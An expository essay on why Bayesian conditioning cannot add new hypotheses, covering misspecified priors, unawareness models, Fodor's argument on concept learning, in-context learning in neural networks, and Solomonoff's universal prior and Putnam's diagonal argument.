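# How learned agents come to represent hypotheses absent from their training

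## Why evidence alone cannot add a hypothesis

Bayesian learning is a theory of how an agent should change its opinions in response to evidence. The agent (a person, a scientific community, a computer program) starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities with each observation. The theory specifies exactly how to choose among the hypotheses the agent already has, but it doesn't cover how to come up with a new one.

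People do come up with new hypotheses. Nobody in 1850 could have assigned general relativity a probability, because nobody had thought of it. By 1919 physicists were testing it against observations of an eclipse.

The same question arises for a learned agent, a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most learned agents today are neural networks, which contain large arrays of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit the data. If training determines what the network predicts about the world, it is unclear how the network could come to represent a possibility that was absent from its training.

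### Conditioning

A hypothesis here is a claim specific enough to imply probabilities for observations, such as "This coin lands heads 60% of the time." An agent's hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses to which it can assign probability, and its prior is the probabilities it assigns them before seeing the evidence in question. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true.

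Conditioning turns a prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into two operations. The agent first drops to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the survivors by a common factor so that they again sum to one. Two surviving possibilities therefore keep the ratio they had before. For a hypothesis H and evidence E the result is Bayes' theorem:

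P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If the prior P(H) is zero, the right-hand side of Bayes' rule becomes P(E | H) × 0 / P(E). This is zero whatever the likelihood, provided the agent gave the evidence a nonzero probability. The posterior becomes the prior for the next update, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, even if it fits every observation better than all its rivals.

A hypothesis outside the space has no P(H) to put into the formula, so it has no posterior, not even zero. The denominator P(E) sums the likelihoods of the evidence under the hypotheses in the space, each weighted by its prior. Dividing by P(E) makes the posteriors of those hypotheses add up to one, so any probability the missing hypothesis should have had goes to them instead.

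An agent with a uniform prior over coin biases between 0 and 1 gives each exact bias probability zero, but it still learns the true bias easily because it gives positive probability to every small interval around it. A prior prevents learning when it gives probability zero to a whole neighbourhood of the truth.

### A coin outside the prior

Suppose an agent is about to watch a coin being flipped. It considers two possible biases (chances of heads), 0.3 and 0.6, and assigns each a probability of one half. The coin is fair, so the true bias, 0.5, is not one of the two it considers.

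At the start the odds between the two hypotheses are even. A head has probability 0.6 under one and 0.3 under the other, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6. A tail has probability 0.4 under one and 0.7 under the other, so each tail multiplies those odds by 4/7. A head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7, or 0.24/0.21. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, in whatever order, the odds for 0.6 over 0.3 are

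(0.24 / 0.21)^50 ≈ 794 to 1

which gives a bias of 0.6 a posterior probability of 99.87%. The agent made no mistake in the arithmetic, and the data were exactly what a fair coin produces on average. It is nearly certain of a falsehood all the same. More data of the same kind only harden the error: after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses the odds stand at about 10^29 to 1.

The evidence also made the agent's forecasts worse. Before the first toss, it gave heads a probability of 0.45, the average of its two hypotheses, which is 0.05 below the true value of 0.5. After a hundred tosses, it gave heads a probability of 0.5996, which is about twice as far off.

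The 99.87% can be read more charitably as the probability that the bias is 0.6, given that it is one of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this approach to the philosophers Abner Shimony and Wesley Salmon, who took an agent's probabilities to hold only relative to the theories under consideration. On this reading, the number is defensible. But the philosopher of science John Earman objected that decisions call for unconditional probabilities, and the coin shows why his objection has some force. Even if an agent treats its probabilities as conditional, acting on its forecast means it will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands heads, though the ticket is worth only 50 cents.

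### Where a misspecified posterior ends up

A prior is misspecified when its hypothesis space does not contain the process that generates the data. The coin agent's behaviour under misspecification is an example of a general result. Stating that result requires a measure of how far a hypothesis is from the truth.

That measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true process gives outcome x the probability p(x) and the hypothesis gives it q(x), the divergence is

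D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [ p(x) / q(x) ]

with the sum running over all outcomes. It is the average amount of log-probability that the hypothesis loses to the truth on each observation. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. For the fair coin:

- against a bias of 0.6, D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204
- against a bias of 0.3, D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.0872

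The gap between them is about 0.0668 per toss. Over 100 tosses that comes to 6.68, and e^6.68 is the 794 from before (up to rounding). The figures agree because, over a long run, the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses grows on average by the difference in their divergences at each observation. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the closer hypothesis, even if the true hypothesis is not among those being compared.

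Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses determined by the model, the prior and the actual distribution of the data. In the version of this result given in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), beliefs concentrate on whichever hypotheses in the support of the prior (roughly, those the prior does not rule out) diverge least from the truth. In the example given there, which has the same structure as the coin example, an agent splits its prior evenly between A and B, but the truth is a third possibility, C. The agent's beliefs converge on whichever of A and B is closer to C.

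The "closer" hypothesis is not always the one numerically nearest to the true bias. If the agent considers only biases of 0.3 and 0.6, it converges on 0.6 whenever the true bias is above about 0.447, which is slightly below the midpoint of 0.45. A true bias of 0.448 is numerically nearer to 0.3, but the agent will still converge on 0.6.

The posterior may also fail to settle. Berk showed that the limiting set can contain several hypotheses and that the probabilities assigned to them need not converge. This happens if the agent tosses a fair coin but considers only biases of 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from fair. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. Over time, that surplus reaches arbitrarily large positive and negative values, so the agent keeps alternating between being almost sure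 of 0.6 and almost sure of 0.4, even though the coin never changes.

The mathematics is this simple for a finite list of coin biases, but larger hypothesis spaces take more care. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates near the divergence-minimizing points in very general spaces, at a speed that depends on how rich the space is and how much prior probability lies near those points. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual requirement, that the prior put probability close to the best available hypothesis, is not enough.

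An agent's actions also affect which data it gets. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the divergence between a hypothesis and the truth depends on how often the agent takes each action, so the best-fitting wrong hypothesis can change when those frequencies change.

*Embedded World-Models*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the theory of AI agents, argues that even a diligent agent cannot avoid some misspecification if it is part of the world it models. To model that world in every detail, it would have to model itself in every detail, and the self-model would need to be as big as the whole agent.

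### How a network comes to have a prior

Nobody writes a list of hypotheses into a neural network, so it is fair to ask in what sense it could have a prior. The answer comes from the way such networks train. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the procedure as a loop:

1. Clear the network's memory of the previous sequence.
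2. Draw a task at random from some distribution of tasks, for example a coin with a random bias.
3. Generate data from that task, for example a hundred tosses.
4. Adjust the weights slightly so that the network predicts each item better from the items before it.

The score in step 4 is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to each item that actually came next, summed over the sequence. Write ξ for the distribution of sequences that the loop generates, and π for the distribution implied by the network's predictions. The network's average loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by exactly D(ξ‖π), the same divergence as before, which is zero only if π equals ξ. A perfectly trained network must therefore predict as ξ does. The prediction under ξ is an average of the tasks' predictions, each weighted by the probability of that task given the sequence so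 far, so the network is conditioning with the training distribution of tasks as its prior. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) credits the clear demonstration, for binary sequences, to Ortega and colleagues in 2019.

During this updating, the network's internal activations change as it reads the sequence, but its weights stay fixed. Adapting to a task in this way, from examples in the input, is called in-context learning. In an example from *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023), a language model sees "up" paired with "down" and "low" paired with "high", then the word "small", and answers "big". *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls this amortized inference, because the network learns the inference rule once, during training, and reuses it on every later input.

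A network's learned prior is the prior it behaves as if it had, inferred from its predictions. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, show how to estimate it. They give an empty input to a network trained on coin tosses, let it generate a long run of tosses from its own predictions, and record the share of heads. The distribution of that share over many runs estimates the learned prior, and starting the runs from some observed tosses gives an estimate of the posterior. For a network trained on all biases equally, both estimates were close to the exact Bayesian answers. The method requires the generated sequences to have certain statistical regularities, which Aswadi and colleagues cannot yet confirm for a real trained network.

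In the coin example, an ideal network's answer depends on its training distribution. If it trained on coins of every bias, all equally likely, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. After 50 heads in 100, that is 51/102, exactly one half. If it trained only on coins with biases 0.3 and 0.6, in equal numbers, it has the same prior as the two-hypothesis agent and gives the same answer after the same tosses, 0.5996, even though 0.5 lies between the two biases it trained on. Zhao makes the same point about broader families of tasks, where a network that has mastered two tasks is not necessarily competent at those in between.

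The fair coin is an out-of-distribution task for the second network, meaning that the training distribution would never or almost never produce it. For the first network it is an ordinary task, even if a bias of exactly 0.5 never came up in training. Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction, calling a task "substantially" novel only if it demands behaviour different from that of every predictor in the training mixture. Some tasks are novel in this sense for the first network too. A device that alternates strictly between heads and tails does not behave like a coin of any bias, and the network would keep giving heads a probability of about one half however long the pattern lasted.

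The algebra shows what a perfect Bayesian predictor can do with a missing hypothesis, but a real network may behave differently. Genewein and colleagues list the reasons it may fall short of the ideal: limited data, limited capacity, imperfect optimization, and inputs unlike anything in training. The last is the case of interest here, and the difference can be favourable, since Panwar and colleagues found networks that generalized to kinds of function absent from their training.

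### What an agent must do beyond conditioning

Suppose the two-hypothesis agent is to end up believing that the coin is fair. It matters first in what sense 0.5 was absent, because an agent that can formulate the idea and gives it probability zero needs a different repair from one that cannot formulate it. It also matters whether a wide enough prior would have spared the agent the trouble. Where a gap remains, conditioning will not close it, and the agent has to do the following:

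1. Allow for the gap, by treating "none of my hypotheses is true" as a live possibility.
2. Notice the gap, by finding that the tosses fit neither 0.3 nor 0.6 well.
3. Produce a candidate, here a bias of 0.5.
4. Give the candidate a probability, and take that probability from somewhere.
5. Score the candidate on the hundred tosses it has already seen and already used.
6. Revise the bets and plans that it made when it knew of only two biases.

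A person with a coin does all six in about a minute, mostly without noticing. Whether anything inside a neural network corresponds to any of them is an experimental question. It is a hard one because a network that correctly forecasts a probability of one half for heads may have just formed the idea of a fair coin, or may have had it all along.

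## Deciding in what sense a hypothesis is absent

An agent that considers only biases of 0.3 and 0.6 might lack the hypothesis of 0.5 for any of three reasons. It may have thought of 0.5 and assigned it probability zero. Its internal notation may have symbols only for 0.3 and 0.6, which makes 0.5 inexpressible. Or it may be able to write any decimal but never have written 0.5, which leaves the hypothesis unconstructed. The agent makes the same forecasts and loses the same amount by betting on them in all three cases, but each case needs a different repair.

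A shopkeeper who finds money missing from the till may be certain that her son did not take it. She understands the accusation but gives it probability zero. Conditioning on evidence cannot raise that probability, so she would have to change her prior to suspect him.

A small child who knows only the counting numbers seems to have no way to express the hypothesis that three people sharing two cakes will each get two-thirds of a cake. She needs a new concept before she can have an opinion about it.

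*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example from the economist Oliver Hart. When Hart was planning his own home, it never occurred to him that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wanted one. He knew what cities, regulations and driveways were but hadn't put the ideas together, and a question from his architect would have been enough to make him do so.

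Whether a hypothesis is inexpressible or unconstructed can depend on how detailed it is. Dekel and colleagues also mention a doctor who, fifty years before they wrote, was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. The doctor knew about viruses, sexual transmission and immunity, and could arguably have put together a rough description of the disease, but could not have described it in terms of the particular cells the virus attacks.

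### Why unawareness is not probability zero

Economists call an agent unaware of a possibility when the agent has not conceived of it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, contrasts this with a lack of information, where the agent has the possibility in mind but does not know whether it is true.

It is tempting to represent unawareness as probability zero, since an unaware agent also acts as though the thing could not happen. Bets bring out the difference. The shopkeeper is certain of her son's innocence, so she would happily stake everything she owns on it. Hart would not have staked his savings on the absence of a driveway regulation, because its absence had not occurred to him either. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, states the general rule: an agent is unaware of an event exactly when it is unaware of the event's negation, whereas an agent that gives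 an event probability zero is certain of the negation. The unaware agent has no probability for either. (An experimenter could not simply have offered Hart the bet, since describing it would have brought the regulation to mind.)

### Why a single state space leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually describe knowledge with a state space Ω, a set of states that each completely describe one way the world might be. An event is a set of states, so the event "it rains" is the set of all states in which it rains. A knowledge operator K maps an event E to the event K(E), the set of states in which the agent knows E. An unawareness operator U maps E to U(E), the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. The symbol ¬ means "not".

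Dekel and colleagues use a story about Sherlock Holmes to show how models in this setting fail to capture unawareness. A house has a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at canine ones. The three possible states are a human intruder, a dog intruder, and no intruder. On a silent night, Holmes infers that nobody came. Watson doesn't draw this inference and still thinks all three states are possible. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because for all he can tell he is in the state where the dog barks and he does know. So he seems to be unaware of a human intruder. In this model, that happens only in the state with no intruder, which makes "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "there was no intruder" the same event. Watson knows that he doesn't know that there was no intruder, and knowing even that much about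 an event means being aware of it. The model therefore makes him aware that he is unaware of a human intruder.

Dekel and colleagues ask that unawareness satisfy three axioms:

- Plausibility: an agent unaware of an event does not know the event, and does not know that it does not know it.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of some specific event. (It may well know that there is something or other it has missed.)
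- AU introspection: an agent unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The usual models of knowledge also satisfy necessitation and monotonicity. Necessitation means that the agent knows whatever is true in every state, or K(Ω) = Ω. Monotonicity means that if E implies F, an agent that knows E also knows F.

These do not fit together. The proof is short, and Hart's driveway will serve for it:

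1. Suppose Hart is unaware of the regulation, E.
2. By AU introspection, he is unaware of being unaware of E.
3. By plausibility, he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of E.
4. By KU introspection, he never knows that he is unaware of E. So "Hart does not know that he is unaware of E" is true in every state, which makes it the event Ω.
5. By steps 3 and 4, Hart does not know Ω.

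In symbols,

U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω)

Necessitation implies that an agent knows Ω in every state, so no agent is ever unaware of anything. Monotonicity causes a similar problem because every event implies Ω, so an agent that does not know Ω cannot know any event.

Dekel and colleagues construct a three-state example that gives up both properties and allows real unawareness. They then rule it out with a milder requirement called weak necessitation, under which an agent that is aware of a claim knows the trivial truths about that claim, such as "if the roof leaks, it leaks". In a standard state space every trivial truth is the same event, Ω. Hart does not know Ω, so he does not know the trivial truth about the roof and is therefore unaware of the roof. The same reasoning applies to every other claim, so an agent that is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

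The result depends on two assumptions that define a "standard" space. The first is that every claim is either true or false in each state. The second is that if two claims are true in exactly the same states, an agent that knows one of them also knows the other.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, objects that a genuinely unaware agent violates necessitation anyway, so necessitation cannot count against the standard model. But a defender of the model would also have to give up or revise weak necessitation, and it is hard to see how someone could have a leaking roof in mind and not know that if it leaks, it leaks. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard spaces may be inadequate for one of them but serve the other two well. The theorem therefore applies less widely than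 its title suggests, but it does rule out the obvious shortcut of writing down a space with every hypothesis in it and marking some of them as things the agent has not thought of.

### A lattice of state spaces

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using states in two ways. A state is both the outside analyst's description of the world and the description from which the agent reasons. If Hart is unaware of the regulation, the states he has in mind should leave it out, so that it is neither true nor false in them. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) models this by replacing the single state space with a family of state spaces, one for each vocabulary.

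Their example concerns a firm that may face a lawsuit and may also make an innovation. A space whose vocabulary covers both has four states. The two spaces that cover only one of them have two states each, and the space that covers neither has a single blank state. The spaces form a lattice, an ordering in which any two vocabularies have a smallest one that includes both and a largest one that they share. A state projects to a space with a smaller vocabulary by dropping the words that space lacks. For example, "lawsuit and no innovation" projects to "lawsuit", and then to the blank state.

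The firm's owner has thought of the lawsuit but not of the innovation. Whichever state in the four-state space is true, he considers only two states possible, "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit", both in the smaller space. He is unaware of the innovation in the sense that it is neither true nor false in those states.

The proof above now fails at step 4. "The owner does not know that he is unaware of the innovation" is true in every state whose vocabulary includes the innovation, and only in those. It is therefore a different event from the trivial truths about the lawsuit, so the owner can know those truths without knowing this one. Heifetz and colleagues prove that their model satisfies all three axioms, as well as weak necessitation, monotonicity, and necessitation for the union of all the spaces.

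The blank state describes what people in the story think of each other, though none of them is that ignorant. Suppose a buyer has thought only of the innovation, and the owner only of the lawsuit. A share is worth $100 as things stand, the lawsuit would take off $20, and the innovation would add $20. The owner thinks a share is worth $80 or $100 and the buyer thinks it is worth $100 or $120, so a price of $100 suits them both. Each supposes that the other has thought of neither event, so neither infers anything from the other's willingness to trade.

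The lattice, though detailed, does not distinguish Hart from the child with the cakes. Both reason in a space that lacks the relevant word, and the model does not specify whether they could have added it themselves.

### Refinement and expansion

An agent's awareness state is the set of propositions it can currently conceive of. Awareness growth, in which it comes to conceive of new ones, takes two forms. Refinement splits a known possibility into finer ones, and expansion adds a possibility outside all the known ones. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates them with a weather example from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Cut down to two states, it looks like this:

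| Awareness state | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| At the start | rainy; sunny |
| After refinement | rainy and humid; rainy and not humid; sunny and humid; sunny and not humid |
| After expansion | rainy; sunny; misty |

In the refined case, someone considers humidity for the first time, and each new state is a more detailed version of an old one. In the expanded case, mist is assumed to be incompatible with both original states, so it needs its own state. Adding a bias of 0.5 to a list that contains only 0.3 and 0.6 is an expansion.

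Whether a new hypothesis counts as a refinement or an expansion depends on what was in the starting list. Schipper describes an agent that draws balls from an urn and allows for red, blue and "a new colour". When a green ball turns up, the agent can name a possibility it could not name before, but this possibility refines the placeholder "a new colour". Other cases involve both refinement and expansion. In Mahtani's example, a guest in a flat hears singing in the shower and assumes that the singer is either the landlord or Bob, the one tenant he knows of. Then it occurs to him that there might be another tenant. This refines the possibility "a tenant" and expands the list "the landlord, Bob". Mahtani uses such cases to argue that a theory of awareness growth must take account of the attitudes agents are disposed to have towards propositions they have not yet conceived of.

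### Fodor's argument

Refinement and expansion describe what has changed once an agent has the new proposition. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the agent could never have acquired that proposition by learning. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) sets out three versions of his argument, published in 1975, 1981 and 2008.

Fodor had in mind experiments in which people see shapes of various sizes and colours, hear that some of them are "daxes", and have to work out what a dax is. The answer might be "anything small or red". Participants think of a candidate, check it against the examples, and keep it or try another. Fodor thought that all concept learning had to work like this, because he could see no other way for evidence to bear rationally on what a person comes to believe. The 1975 argument then runs as follows:

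1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what it applies to, and to confirm that hypothesis.
2. A learner can test only the hypotheses it can express.
3. If the new concept is a combination of concepts the learner has, like "small or red", then the learner could already express it.
4. If the new concept is primitive, meaning that no combination of other concepts expresses it, then a hypothesis about it has to contain the concept itself. The learner cannot form that hypothesis without already having the concept.
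5. So learning never increases what a learner can express.

Rule and Piantadosi compare this to a programming language. No program written in Python will let Python express something it could not express before.

In 1981 Fodor added that attempts to define everyday words in simpler terms had nearly all failed. Most everyday concepts, including CARBURETOR, therefore looked primitive, and so unlearned. He admitted that he was not convinced himself. By 2008 he had decided that he didn't need the claim about definitions. He argued that anyone who can think of a thing as green or triangular already has the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, so people cannot learn even combinations of simpler concepts. He allowed that experience might produce concepts by some brute process in the brain, but he would not call that learning.

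The 1975 version extends the limitation of conditioning to concepts. Rule and Piantadosi note that it also applies to neural networks, since training selects among possible weight settings, all of which were available before training began.

### Latent and explicit hypothesis spaces

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, replies that a learner has two hypothesis spaces. The latent space contains every hypothesis the learner could represent. The explicit space contains those it has constructed and can compare, test and use. The paper compares the learner to an English typewriter with unlimited paper. The typewriter's latent space includes *The Tempest* but nothing in Russian, and its explicit space is whatever someone has typed so far.

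Being in the latent space is a very weak property for a hypothesis to have. A typewriter with fifty keys can produce about 10^170 different strings of a hundred characters, but we wouldn't say it has thought of any of them.

On Perfors's account, generating a hypothesis moves it from the latent space to the explicit one, where testing compares it with the others. A learner generates hypotheses by changing the parts they are built from. If its hypotheses are bell curves, for example, it gets a new curve by changing the mean or the variance, and it does not need to have the new curve in mind beforehand. How a system should search a large latent space is a separate problem.

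Perfors argues that the latent space cannot grow through learning. Any rule for adding hypotheses to it would determine which ones could be added, and those would make up a larger space that was there from the start. The only alternative is for hypotheses to appear at random, with no explanation. So she accepts Fodor's 1975 conclusion and calls it "true but trivial".

On the 2008 conclusion, Fodor is right that a learner must have a concept by the time it tests a hypothesis that contains it, but it doesn't follow that the learner had the concept before it formed the hypothesis. A defender of Fodor could answer that forming a hypothesis isn't learning, because the evidence played no part in producing its content. *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) replies that a learner that samples hypotheses at random can hit by chance on one that it had no prior ability to produce, and then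 use evidence to confirm it in the usual way. Whether to call the whole process learning seems to be largely a question of terminology.

For an agent with money at stake, the concession to Fodor matters little if the agent can write any decimal, because 0.5 was then in its latent space all along. Its bets were bad because 0.5 was not in its explicit space, and constructing the hypothesis would have fixed them. The concession matters a lot if the agent's notation can express only 0.3 and 0.6, because nothing it can construct will help. Rule and Piantadosi think that people are in the first position. They doubt that humans can gain any more theoretical expressive power, but since time and memory are short, building new concepts out of old ones still changes what people can express in practice.

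The psychologist Susan Carey argues instead that learning produces new primitives. Her main case is number. As Rule and Piantadosi describe it, children know the counting words as a list of empty placeholders and can also represent small sets of objects. They match the first few words to those sets, form an analogy between the order of the list and the sizes of the sets, and extend it to the rest of the list. The resulting number concepts exceed anything they could represent innately. The philosopher Georges Rey responded that children must already have had the raw ability to express these concepts, and that Carey had explained only how they came to use it.

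Rule and Piantadosi point out that the answer depends on which analogies a child can form, and Carey does not specify this. Perfors's regress applies here too, because a fully specified procedure for forming analogies would have its own latent space. But a child gets the counting words from other people, a little like a typewriter being fitted with Cyrillic keys. Whether the latent space has grown depends on whether one counts the keys as part of the machine.

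### The three kinds of absence in a neural network

A neural network's latent space also depends on what we count as fixed. If the weights can change, it contains everything the architecture could compute with any weights, which Perfors describes as a large space of continuous functions. If the weights are frozen after training, it contains only what the trained network can compute on some input. The two spaces can differ a great deal. For example, further training on coins of every bias could teach the 0.3-and-0.6 network to forecast a fair coin correctly. But with its weights frozen, an ideal version of that network moves towards a forecast of 0.6 as it sees more tosses of the fair coin. A bias of 0.5 is therefore inexpressible for the frozen network, but unconstructed if its weights can change.

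For language models there seems to be an easy test of whether a hypothesis is present: write it down as a sentence and see what probability the model gives it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

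with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so every finite string has a positive probability too. A sentence of twenty tokens in which each one had only a one-in-a-million chance would still have a probability of 10^-120. There are exceptions in practice, because a computer may round a tiny number down to zero and some sampling settings discard unlikely tokens. Otherwise, a sentence that never occurred in training does not have probability zero.

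But a sentence is a piece of data for a language model, in the way that a run of tosses is data for the coin agent, and an agent can give positive probability to data without having the hypothesis that explains them. The two-hypothesis agent gives positive probability to every finite sequence of heads and tails. To any particular sequence of 100 tosses with 50 heads it gives

½ (0.21^50 + 0.24^50) ≈ 5 × 10^-32

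The same sequence has a probability of about 8 × 10^-31 if the coin is fair, which is roughly fifteen times higher. The agent gives some probability to every sequence a fair coin could produce, but it has no hypothesis that the coin is fair.

A program that picks tokens uniformly at random gives positive probability to every sentence in every physics textbook, but it represents no physics. A system can also represent a hypothesis without being able to produce sentences. For example, a network trained only on coin flips, with coins of every bias, has a bias of 0.5 within its learned prior.

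A language model's probability measures how likely text is to come next, which depends on what people write as well as on what is true. A model trained only on text from before 1850 would give a positive probability to the sentence "Clocks run slower at the foot of a mountain than at its summit." The sentence is true and follows from general relativity, and every word in it was available in 1850. But the model would also give a positive probability to the same sentence with "faster" in place of "slower". It could produce either sentence by chance, with nothing in the network connecting that sentence to the fall of a stone or the bending of starlight. A network that represented the theory would make those connections, and its predictions about stones and starlight would change along with its predictions about clocks. The sentence has a positive probability whether the theory is unconstructed,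 meaning that the trained network could make those connections but never has, or inexpressible, meaning that it could not make them without further training.

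## Starting with a prior wide enough to leave nothing out

If an agent cannot add hypotheses by conditioning, it could start with all of them. A network trained on coins of every bias handles a fair coin easily but fails on a device that strictly alternates heads and tails. A wider prior would also cover the alternating device, and one might hope to keep widening the prior until it covers every hypothesis.

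But a prior that includes every possibility doesn't ensure that an agent can learn. Suppose an agent gives the same probability to each of the 2^100 possible sequences of 100 tosses. After 99 heads in a row, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, and they are equally probable, so the agent still gives heads a probability of one half. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a general version of this result, known as a No Free Lunch theorem. An agent with a uniform prior over all functions from one finite set to another learns nothing about unseen inputs from the ones it has seen. To learn anything about them, it has to favour some functions from the start.

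### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed favouring whatever a computer can produce from a short program. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits. The chance that the bits spell out a particular program of length ℓ is 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program is about a thousand times as likely as a 20-bit one. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a sequence x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

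M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

with the sum running over every program p whose output begins with x.

A program can keep reading random bits while it runs, so the prior covers chance processes as well as fixed patterns. For example, a very short program can simulate a fair coin by copying the random bits to its output. In effect, M is a weighted average of every probability distribution that a program can generate. Each distribution μ has a weight of roughly 2^−K(μ), where K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

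Solomonoff proved that an agent using M soon predicts almost as well as one that knows μ. As Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, state the result, if μ generates the data then

Σ E[ (M(next symbol) − μ(next symbol))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

where both probabilities are conditional on the symbols so far, E is the average over the sequences μ might produce, and the sum runs over all time steps and all possible next symbols. The sum has infinitely many terms and a finite limit, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

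### Two small cases

Consider a toy machine on which only three programs print anything.

| Output | Length in bits | Weight | Probability at the start | After H, T | After H, T, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H H H H … | 2 | 1/4 | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |
| H T H T … | 3 | 1/8 | 2/7 | 2/3 | 0 |
| H T T H T T … | 4 | 1/16 | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1 |

Suppose the longest of these programs generates the data. All three predict a head on the first toss. The second and third tosses are both tails, and the agent gives them probabilities of 3/7 and 1/3 in turn. After that it is certain of the right program and makes no more errors. Its squared errors add up to about 1.54, within the bound of 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77.

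An agent can make only a limited number of mistakes on a fixed pattern. Each time it gives the actual symbol a probability of one half or less, the probability it assigns to the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below the weight of the true program, here 2^−4, so this can happen at most four times.

For an example with a chance process, we can return to the agent that considers only biases of 0.3 and 0.6. We give it the fair coin as a third hypothesis, with a prior of 2^−10, as if its program were ten bits long, and divide the rest evenly between the other two. If half the tosses are heads, the fair coin becomes more probable than 0.6 after about 306 tosses, and after 1,000 it is more than a million times as probable. The bound on the agent's total error is 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9. Each forecast of 0.6 for a fair coin adds 0.02 to that total, so on average the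 agent can make no more than about 347 forecasts that bad, however many tosses it sees.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

However, nobody can compute M. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963, the year before Solomonoff's proposal, that shows why this is unavoidable. He was arguing against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reduces the argument to a conflict between two requirements. A universal learner should eventually come to expect any computable pattern, meaning any pattern a program can print, and it should be computable itself.

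Take any computable predictor and build a sequence to defeat it:

1. Compute the predictor's probability that the first toss will be heads.
2. If this is more than 0.5, make the toss tails. Otherwise make it heads.
3. Show the predictor that toss, compute its probability of heads for the next one, and apply the same rule.
4. Repeat for ever.

A computer can carry out every step of these instructions, so they are a program and the sequence they produce is computable. Yet the predictor never gives a probability above 0.5 to the toss that actually comes, so it never learns the pattern.

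We can try this on the ideal network trained on coins of every bias, which forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. The forecast starts at 1/2, so the first toss is heads. It then rises to 2/3, so the second is tails, and returns to 1/2, so the third is heads. The sequence that defeats this predictor is H T H T H T, which is what the alternating device produces.

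We could add the alternating device to the predictor's prior, but the new predictor is also computable, so it fails on some other device. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a rival predictor that confidently predicts the opposite needs only about as much computing time as the original. Systematically adding such rivals makes the mixture much slower to compute and still leaves another one out.

### What the argument rules out

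Solomonoff's prior learns every computable pattern, so it cannot itself be computable. To estimate M(x), one could run all programs in parallel and add 2^−ℓ to a running total each time a program of length ℓ prints x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). But a program that hasn't printed x yet may still do so, and no general method can determine whether it will, so one can't know how far the total is from M(x).

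Sterkenburg describes such a quantity as semi-computable. No computable distribution can cover all the computable ones, because Putnam's construction would defeat it. But some distributions in the wider semi-computable class, including M, do cover that whole class.

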